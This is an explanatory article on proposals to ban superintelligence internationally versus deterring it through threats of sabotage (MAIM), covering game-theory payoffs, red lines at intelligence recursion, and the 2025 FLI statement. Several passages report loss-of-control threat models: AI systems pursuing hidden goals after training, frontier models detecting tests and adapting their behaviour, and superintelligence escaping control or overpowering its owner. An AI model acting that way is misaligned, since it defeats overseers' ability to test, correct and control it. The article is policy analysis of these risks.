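# Explicit international prohibitions on superintelligence as an alternative to deterrence

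## Superintelligence and the two ways states might hold back from it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, though several large companies are trying to. Governments that fear the result have two broad ways to avoid building it. Rival states can threaten to sabotage one another's projects, so that none expects an attempt to build superintelligence to succeed. Alternatively, governments can publicly agree to ban such projects or cap their size.

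Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), count only economically relevant tasks in their definition of superintelligence and acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on one. Many writers distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because AI systems can do AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), use the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems build their successors. In their example, one AI system does world-class research at 100 times human pace, so 10,000 copies would do the work of a million researchers who never stop. Even if this labour sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development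 would take one year.

As of December 2026, AI research relies heavily on AI but is not yet autonomous. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came with a warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included, and is based largely on tasks with clear answers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates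 that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. This assumes that one uncertain doubling will repeat, so it is a weak forecast, but governments cannot rule it out.

### Two fears

One fear is that superintelligence could give a single state overwhelming power. Hendrycks and colleagues call the extreme case a strategic monopoly, in which one state could upset the nuclear balance and decide its rivals' fate. Superintelligence might make this possible by speeding up all military research at once. It might locate the submarines and mobile launchers that would now survive a first strike, or design a missile defence that stops any surviving missiles. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), the leap in capability would have to defeat nuclear retaliation and happen very fast, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual one.

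Neither condition is certain to hold. The political scientist James Fearon argues that states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and other analysts expect espionage to eliminate any lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports both doubts but adds that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could push a state to act early in a crisis.

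The other fear is that nobody would be able to control a superintelligence. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding behaviour they can observe, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A system may therefore act as intended in training and pursue something else afterwards. Testing is an imperfect safeguard because current frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour, as Rendall and colleagues note. A superintelligence could also do harm without hostile intentions, by consuming resources that people need. Experts disagree about the odds. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Hendrycks and colleagues think that losing control is the default outcome if anyone starts a full-speed recursion.

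A state that fears falling behind may run this risk knowingly. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that officials in an AI race could tolerate a double-digit percentage risk.

### The race as a choice between two states

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between racing to superintelligence and holding back. The pessimistic view treats this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon from the research organisation RAND, models the contest along these lines. Katzke and Futerman argue that it is a trust dilemma instead. The table gives A's payoff in each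 case, and B's payoffs mirror them. The trust-dilemma figures are Katzke and Futerman's, and changing one of them produces a prisoner's dilemma.

| What the states do | A's payoff in a trust dilemma | A's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| A races, B holds back | 2 | 12 |
| A holds back, B races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 12 rather than 10 if B holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if B races. In the trust dilemma, A still does better by racing if B races, but if B holds back, A does better by holding back too, getting 10 rather than 2. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are then both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone. Both states prefer mutual restraint, but each lacks confidence that the other will hold back.

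The argument depends on racing alone being worth only 2. Katzke and Futerman grant the premises of the case for racing, that superintelligence would confer a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed and put survival first. They argue from these premises that racing endangers the leading state itself. Rivals who understood the stakes would have reason to attack its data centres and chip factories before the project finished. Tight security would not help much, because rivals could keep pace if their spies got in and would have only force left if they didn't.

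Even if the leader escapes attack, it could lose control of its own system. A decisive advantage presupposes very rapid improvement in AI, which leaves the least time to develop methods of control, and a system able to overwhelm great-power militaries could also overwhelm its owner. A system that obeyed would still give enormous power to the few people who commanded it. Katzke and Futerman think this weakens the argument that the United States must race to protect liberal democracy.

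The payoffs in the table determine how much A must trust B for restraint to be worthwhile. If B holds back with probability p, A expects 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Holding back is better whenever p exceeds one ninth, about 11%. This reasoning underlies Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspections could be far from perfect and still sustain an agreement.

The 11% figure, however, depends on illustrative payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, A would need p above 50%. Katzke and Futerman also give a much less encouraging example, in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also believes that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as bad as losing control. Racing then carries a 10% risk of disaster and abstaining carries 20%,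 so the United States races. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure of Chinese restraint.

Roussel and colleagues ask how harmful a catastrophe would have to be for states to do better by holding back than by racing. In their model, a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. They measure the harm from that catastrophe, C, in units of the benefit from winning safely. The other variables are the gap in capability between the states, the size of the winner's advantage, and technological uncertainty.

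Take two evenly matched states, a winner-takes-all contest and low uncertainty. The paper's formulas then give these results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C lies between about 1.6 and 8.9, the states face a trust dilemma.
- If C is above about 8.9, each state holds back even if its rival races.

If the winner's advantage is reduced by 30%, the lower threshold drops to about 0.8. If the states are unequal, the leader can pause out of caution while the laggard races to overtake it. A state that pauses in this model can still win later by the safe route, so the result supports a temporary halt better than a permanent ban. The result also depends on what governments believe C to be. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, polls and new AI safety institutes as evidence that the perceived cost is rising, but none of these shows that any government puts it above the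 threshold.

Other work supports a similar conclusion without assigning specific numbers. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND publication, finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to game models of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Rendall and colleagues, who use no formal model, describe a triple risk of losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of AI. They argue that at most one state can win, and that it might not be the United States. They are less sure about the risk of war than Katzke and Futerman, because they doubt that policymakers who regard superintelligence as science fiction would attack a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research. They think an attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. They stress loss of control most, because a race takes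 time and money away from safety research and makes cooperation on it harder.

Rendall and colleagues also question whether the United States and China are racing at all. In public, China does not obviously talk or behave as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Washington has let the American chip designer Nvidia ship its H200 AI chips to China under certain conditions. This public conduct does not rule out a secret project. But in a trust dilemma, a state that wrongly believes its rival is racing has reason to race as well, and Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could push China into one.

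### Tacit and declared restraint

States might hold back from superintelligence tacitly or under a declared rule. Under tacit restraint, each side holds back without a written agreement because it expects the other to do the same or to retaliate. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the 2025 proposal that states deter bids for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage them, relies on tacit restraint. A prohibition, such as the one that signatories of an October 2025 statement called for, is a publicly declared rule against developing superintelligence, either permanently or until stated conditions are met.

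If B can credibly threaten to wreck A's data centres, A's payoff from racing falls. Inspections raise p, A's confidence that B is holding back, without changing the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman think a public promise to hold back does little without threats or inspections, because damage to a state's reputation cannot outweigh a threat to its survival.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium on similar grounds. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the halt, such as hacking, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. They add that states will break treaties that aren't backed by the threat of force. Katzke and Futerman reply that a state in a trust dilemma has no motive to cheat unless it thinks others are cheating, and that the prospect of war may be enough to enforce a treaty. Their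 treaty would therefore also have a threat behind it, though an unwritten one.

Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying may also see its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept that this makes arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about arms control for superintelligence, because a project to build it would probably look different from most civilian AI work and no economy would yet depend on it.

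### Banning an outcome or capping an input

States could declare a ban on superintelligence itself or a cap on an input needed to build it. A ban addresses the feared outcome directly, but inspectors cannot look for a system that does not yet exist, and progress toward it is becoming harder to track. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A cap limits something that developers need and outsiders can count, usually computation.

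A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers, and the total FLOP used measures the size of the training run. A single chip performing 10^15 operations per second would need more than 3,000 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 11,600 such chips working without a break, and more in practice, because chips lose time waiting for data. Ordinary processors are far too slow, so developers use specialised AI chips that carry out many operations in parallel, and they link them in large data centres that draw a great deal of power. Katzke and Futerman expect rivals to spot construction on that scale from outside the country.

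A compute cap, or legal limit on training FLOP, takes advantage of this, but the link between computation and capability is loosening. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller unmonitored ones could become dangerous sooner. Rendall and colleagues likewise expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. Caputo (2025) had already described in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* how companies were turning to "reasoning", which uses extra computation when a model answers a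 question. A cap on training alone does not count that computation.

The choice between a ban and mutual threats depends on which kind of restraint states could establish more easily and which they could maintain, and these may not be the same. Threats need no negotiation, and Hendrycks and colleagues believe the major powers are already close to a standoff based on them. But unless rivals spell out their limits, each government has to guess what would provoke an attack. A ban restrains nobody until governments have defined what it covers, signed it and found a way to check on one another, but after that they at least know what they have promised not to build.

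## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is both a forecast and a recommendation. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that powerful states will threaten to sabotage any rival project that seems close to superintelligence, even if no government adopts deterrence as a policy. They recommend that governments turn these threats into an orderly system, since improvised attacks would be more dangerous. Six months after the paper appeared, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defended both the forecast and the recommendation against critics.

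### How the threat would work

Deterrence by threat of sabotage starts from states' fear that a rival will gain a strategic monopoly. Hendrycks and Khoja worry less about any particular weapon than about how quickly the leading state could develop new ones. Promises of peaceful use would do little to ease this fear, and in their example Russia would take no comfort from American assurances. The risk of the leading state losing control of its AI would alarm even its allies.

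*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article that shares authors with *Superintelligence Strategy*, considers a case in which the United States is the threatened country. It argues that if Beijing were about to reach a superintelligence that could improve itself, Washington might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, whether or not Beijing could control what it was building. It predicts that Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin would react in the same way to an American project.

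All this assumes a large gap between the leading state and the rest. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney pointed out that China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal American models. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could become a huge one if the leader started an intelligence recursion. They add that most frontier AI companies are planning for one, so governments can't base their security on the hope that it will fail.

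Sabotage also has to be feasible. Frontier AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Most AI companies have weak security, which exposes their work to foreign intelligence services. Powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI chips for months or years. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a developer could fix these weaknesses only slowly and would fall behind while doing so. Even a bluff might do some damage. Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) that China could claim to have planted malicious code in an American model, which might leave the United States unable to trust the system for military use.

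The last step in the argument is that a state expecting sabotage will decide the attempt isn't worth making. Strategists call this deterrence by denial because the threat is that the project will fail, whereas deterrence by punishment threatens further harm that would outweigh the benefits of success.

Denial changes the payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where a state gets 12 from racing alone and 10 from mutual restraint. Suppose the rival has a probability s of wrecking the project, and that a wrecked project is worth 1. Racing alone then yields 12(1 − s) + s, or 12 − 11s, which falls below 10 once s exceeds about 18%. If racing alone were worth 100 instead of 12, s would have to exceed about 91%. These numbers are illustrative, but there is a tension in the argument. The more decisive superintelligence looks, the more reason a rival has to sabotage it, but the more reliable the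 sabotage must be to deter a state from racing. In *Refining MAIM*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a determined state.

Delaney's December 2025 review assumes that the United States is in the lead and breaks the forecast into three conditions. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then set American AI development back by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, but he takes the idea seriously, and 25% is well short of the near-inevitability that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest.

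### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder. A worried state would begin with espionage and covert sabotage. If the project continued, it could move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the other side several chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a milder step is enough.

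The paper proposes several measures to keep this process from escalating. Governments would tell one another which projects they consider threatening and how they might respond, and would revise these understandings as the technology changed. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also allow some inspection of each other's facilities, assisted by AI systems, so that they did not have to rely on spies alone.

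The oddest of the measures is for states to avoid hardening their projects too heavily against sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for keeping advanced chips and models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Together, these aims would require a laboratory that criminals can't break into but a foreign government can. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. This deterrence therefore depends on governments leaving a valuable industry exposed, and any of them could start protecting it without breaking a promise.

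Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the ladder would help even against a state determined to race. Early acts of sabotage would show that its rivals were serious. If the rivals tied their threats to especially risky methods, such as recursion, the state would have a reason to choose slower and safer ones. It would also have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it refused to negotiate and kept fortifying its data centres, other governments would have much better evidence of its intentions before they considered anything more drastic.

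The political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND warned that a state with bad intelligence might misjudge a rival's progress and attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but say that the race itself creates this danger and that MAIM would reduce it by adding communication and intermediate steps. This is a good answer if the alternative is an unmanaged race, but a weaker one if the alternative is a ban, because a ban that held would stop the projects that make states consider attacking.

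### Preemption and retaliation

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would survive with enough weapons to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work, including that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, that the victim knows who launched it, and that retaliation is very likely to succeed. They argue that AI development offers none of these assurances, because a state might not see a dangerous project coming, might not know who had sabotaged its own, and couldn't be confident that an attack would work.

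*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the contrast in a formula. Let π be the probability that a nuclear first strike destroys the victim's arsenal, D the damage to the attacker if it fails, and I the cost of making the attempt. If the attacker gets nothing by waiting, striking first pays only if victory is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With I = 10 and D = 100, victory must be worth more than 120 if the strike has a 50% chance of success, and more than 1,000 if the chance is 10%. A secure arsenal pushes π towards zero, so no realistic prize is large enough to justify a strike. The paper argues that nothing similar protects the loser of a race to AGI. If the system obeys the winner, the loser cannot retaliate, and if it escapes control, both sides suffer.

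Hendrycks and Khoja accept that retaliation would come too late but say that MAIM was never meant to rely on it. The rival acts before the project succeeds, an approach they compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The rival does not have to admit responsibility, because a developer that expects its project to fail has little reason to start, whoever causes the failure. MAD has helped to prevent nuclear war for decades, but they argue that MAIM needs to hold for only some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement that they can verify.

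Their earlier language was less consistent. The TIME article said that the United States should make clear that a threatening project "will provoke retaliation". The later formulation is clearer and answers much of Wildeford and Delaney's comparison, but it leaves a problem with anonymous sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early attacks can signal to a rival that it has crossed a line, but an attack that nobody claims may look like an accident, or the victim may blame the wrong country. Secret sabotage can still wreck a project, but secrecy makes the escalation ladder a poor means of communication.

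Under MAIM, a state also has to act before it has proof of superintelligence, because by the time it has proof, it may be too late to respond. Under MAD, a state with a secure nuclear arsenal can wait for proof of an attack and still respond.

### From threats to agreements

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence is achievable mainly because its minimal form needs no new treaty. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology, and military cyber units already prepare attacks on foreign computer systems, so neither needs a new mandate.

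The two authors, however, see deterrence as the most likely route to cooperation rather than an alternative to it. Rival states would need inspections to trust a halt, and they won't build the means of inspection without a strong reason, which the threat of sabotage would provide. Espionage would give each side only a rough picture of the other's projects, so a state that feared being attacked by mistake would have reason to let inspectors in. With better information, governments could then agree on more precise limits and enforce them by threatening to sabotage violators.

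This is the strongest part of the case for MAIM, because it explains why a government that doesn't trust its rival might open its data centres to that rival. It also narrows the difference between threats and a ban. Hendrycks and Khoja say the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement, which are also the hardest parts of a treaty. Their claim that MAIM is more feasible than a ban therefore applies mostly to the beginning, before states have to solve those problems.

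Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of an attack gives states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis argues that this process may never get started, because a state that needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed a line can't credibly threaten to attack for crossing it. It would have to threaten something else instead, such as ordinary AI projects or targets outside AI, and that looks more like blackmail than self-defence. The objection is weaker while AI companies remain easy to spy on, because espionage can supply the first evidence, but it will grow stronger as they improve their security, which they have commercial reasons to do even if no government asks them to.

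Threats could also make the target less willing to compromise. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States might instead promise massive retaliation for any attack, protect its data centres and hide its progress. American politicians might find this easier than making concessions to China under threat, which their opponents could call giving in to blackmail. There is little evidence about which response is more likely. Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development on both sides but didn't stop it. He admits that this is a small sample, and players in a game don't face the real consequences of escalation. Still, the games suggest that states could keep sabotaging each other without reaching an agreement.

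### The dispute over red lines

A state can avoid crossing a red line only if it knows roughly where the line is, and its rivals can respond only if they can tell when it has crossed. A nuclear missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, but Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI has no equivalent. A state could approach superintelligence through what strategists call salami slicing, taking many small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

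Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable threshold for sabotage. They say sabotage would clearly be justified if a rival state set a huge fleet of AI systems to work on such a recursion. Recursion is also the step they fear most, and ordinary AI development could continue below the threshold.

The difficulty is that companies are approaching recursion gradually. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations, held in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a research project, and eventually runs the whole research cycle. The interviewees disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, but almost all favoured greater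 transparency. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the results may not represent the field.

More recent figures show the same gradual change. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. A rival tracking that figure would have to decide what level was intolerable.

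A simple calculation shows why it is hard to choose where to draw the line. Suppose AI did its share of the research instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace. Automating 26% of the work would make research about 1.35 times as fast, automating 90% would make it ten times as fast, and automating 99% would make it 100 times as fast. Most of the possible speedup comes as automation approaches 100%, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that the danger lies in recursion. But a decade of progress in one year, which Hendrycks and colleagues give as an example of a dangerous speedup, could happen while people still did a tenth of the work, so a line drawn at full autonomy would come too late to prevent it. A government could also claim to be within the limit by leaving a few people in charge of some steps.

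Other wordings have different loopholes. Field and colleagues quote a consensus statement from a Beijing meeting of AI scientists: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". This addresses the fear of an AI system acting on its own, but it wouldn't cover a recursion that a government had approved, which worries a rival most.

Abecassis also objects that recursion may be too close to superintelligence to serve as a warning. In his view, waiting until fully automated research has begun means responding as late as possible. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage.

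The available estimates mostly support them on this point. Chan and colleagues use historical data to compare the growth of AI's research labour with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If their central estimates hold and nothing else slows research down, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation. The data are limited, and shortages of computing power or slow training runs could lengthen the process. However, rivals could act only in the time left after they had noticed the recursion and agreed on what it was. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that reliable observation would be harder than *Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges.

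Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example. But states could start with some ambiguity and reduce it through continuing talks.

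They have persuaded at least one critic, Delaney, who accepts in his later review that ambiguity can deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would cause a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, he writes, but it is still more cautious than it would be if nobody ever responded. He also accepts that gradual escalation can show a rival where the limits are. But he still describes recursion as a fuzzy and continuous threshold.

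The cyberattack example is less convincing than it first appears, because it involves retaliation. The United States could assess the damage after the power grid failed and then decide whether it was bad enough to justify a response. A state practising MAIM would have to decide before the harm occurred, using incomplete evidence about a research programme. Ambiguity may make the developing state more cautious, but it doesn't help the watching state decide when to act. The watching state risks attacking a harmless project if it acts too early, and losing its only chance to prevent the harm if it waits too long.

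Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a line at recursion turns out to be too late, the transparency measures that MAIM encourages would help states fall back on earlier lines with wider safety margins. Abecassis also wants earlier lines, but much further back, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. He doubts that a line based on a model's abilities would work, because developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do and can extend its abilities after training. General improvements in programming also tend to make a model better at AI research, even when nobody intended that.

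Chips and data centres are easier to count, but limiting them would restrict much ordinary AI development. Abecassis acknowledges that this would delay some of the technology's benefits. Threats would also be harder to justify because, as Wildeford and Delaney observe, most governments regard training AI systems as normal and missile strikes on data centres as unthinkable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand the danger, and note that nuclear deterrence would have seemed absurd in 1930. Until then, a state that threatened to attack a data centre merely for exceeding a size limit would be enforcing a rule that nobody else had accepted.

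## The 2025 call for a prohibition and the campaign for a ban

Supporters of a ban want governments to publicly accept a rule first and work out the details later. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, released a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that should not be lifted until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead.

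*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), FLI's press release for the 2025 launch (FLI's website dates it 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. This is a lower bar than greatly outperforming them at essentially all tasks. Both conditions must hold before the prohibition ends, so it could last a few years or forever. In the release, supporters differ on whether to call it a ban. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who signed, says it is not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, says experts want to ban superintelligence.

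### Signatures and a poll

The signatories came from both ends of American politics and from outside it. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, pioneers of modern AI, signed alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Prince Harry; the Pope's adviser on AI; and Andrew Yao, a leading computer scientist in Beijing. Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed.

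The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced more than 15,000 signatures on the day of the launch. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind *Superintelligence Strategy*, soon reported over 50,000. By the end of October, FLI's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* gave the total as "almost 65,000", slightly fewer than in its title. The number of Nobel laureates who had signed rose from five to eight.

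These totals show how quickly the call spread, but not how common the view is, because people chose whether to sign. Who signed matters more. Critics had dismissed superintelligence as a fringe concern, and the Center for AI Safety argued that such a broad list of signatories made it harder to do so. However, most of the politicians and officials FLI named had already left office, and none of them could commit a government to anything.

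FLI released a national US poll with the statement. In it, 73% of respondents supported robust regulation, 5% favoured the current unregulated development, and 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The press release gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the questions, which can greatly affect answers on a subject that most people rarely think about.

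Tegmark claimed, based on the 5% figure, that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because the other 95% could include people who were undecided or who wanted some rules and a fast pace. The 64% figure is more relevant and shows a clear majority for waiting, but it doesn't show how many of those people would still want to wait if China went ahead. In other polling that FLI reported that month, nearly 70% of US voters considered oversight of AI companies very or extremely important, but a voter can want oversight and still oppose a ban.

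### What the statement leaves open

The policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that the statement gave no details of how a moratorium would work. The writer Scott Alexander and others replied that a public consensus can motivate people to work out the details. Both points are reasonable, but the missing details are the ones rival governments would be most likely to disagree about.

The statement doesn't specify who would declare a scientific consensus, how much dissent would be acceptable, or whether scientists employed by AI companies would count. It also requires agreement that superintelligence *will* be built safely, which is stricter than agreement that it could be. Scientists would have to assess a particular developer's plans as well as the theory. If American scientists approved an American company's plan and Chinese scientists did not, the US government might consider the prohibition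 lifted while the Chinese government considered it violated.

Public consent raises similar problems. A poll, a referendum and a vote in parliament could all measure it and produce different results. The statement also doesn't specify which countries' publics have to agree. FLI polled only Americans, although its supporters say that superintelligence would endanger everyone.

It is also unclear what "development" covers. The word could refer only to the final training run, or it could include automated AI research and the design of faster chips. A very broad prohibition might cover safety research too. Scientists could hardly agree that superintelligence was safe without studying systems that came close to it, so such a prohibition might prevent anyone from meeting the first condition.

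The statement names nobody to impose the prohibition or punish violators. This vagueness probably helped it attract signatures, since Russell could support it as a safety requirement and others as a ban. But the statement gives a government no criteria for checking whether a rival is complying.

### The case for a public rule

ControlAI, a nonprofit that has been briefing lawmakers since November 2024, is trying to turn the call into law. Its website, *Superintelligent AI*, describes a campaign to inform the public, help people write to their representatives, and brief the representatives directly. By August 2026 it had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Germany. It listed more than 125 British and more than 30 Canadian lawmakers as supporters.

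Not all of them have endorsed a ban. In June 2026 Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and chief executive, described the British and Canadian group as calling for binding limits, "up to a ban". Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that when a British bill to prohibit superintelligence appeared in September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it.

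ControlAI says common knowledge of the threat is essential to preventing it. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. An official who privately fears superintelligence may say nothing because colleagues seem unconcerned, and those colleagues may be silent for the same reason. A public statement signed by well-known people can end this silence in a way that private briefings can't.

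A company that wanted to slow down could also cite a public rule that bound its competitors too, and an engineer could cite it to refuse work that it forbade. Some employees of AI companies seem to want such a rule. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quoted Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, in support of the American bill. Scholz, speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

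Supporters also hope to make the pursuit of superintelligence disreputable. Companies now advertise it as a goal. Miotti quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describing the company as "before anything else" a superintelligence research company. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who signed the FLI statement, calls creating such machines immoral. In FLI's podcast interview *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, Miotti drew comparisons with tobacco regulation. Any stigma has not spread far. On 22 September 2026, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence".

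*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), an essay in the magazine *Persuasion*, argues that a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives, so no country could use one as a weapon. Some headlines misattribute the essay to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, a columnist at the magazine. The essay also argues that research on controlling AI is falling behind research on making it more capable, and that even if a scientist solved the control problem, nothing would stop another company or country from going ahead without the solution.

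The proposed treaty would require each member to stop anyone from building superintelligence on its territory. Members could respond to a non-member's project with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. Miotti thinks they could monitor compliance because advanced AI depends on a few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the best chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Large data centres are also visible from space, and the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Miotti warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), an essay published in September, urged governments not to wait for another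 warning shot.

Much of this depends on the claim that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building superintelligence. A government that accepted this claim would see little to gain from cheating, but one that thought it had a 90% chance of keeping control, like the one in Katzke and Futerman's example, might see a great deal to gain. ControlAI's campaign could therefore matter most by changing what officials fear. Roussel and colleagues' model implies that a treaty would be much easier to keep if a campaign convinced both sides of the danger. But ControlAI reports briefing lawmakers in only four countries, and China is not one of them. If only one side were convinced, it could end up holding back while the other raced.

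### Two bills

In September 2026, lawmakers in London and Washington introduced bills to ban superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), a TIME report, linked both bills to growing fears that powerful systems would escape human control.

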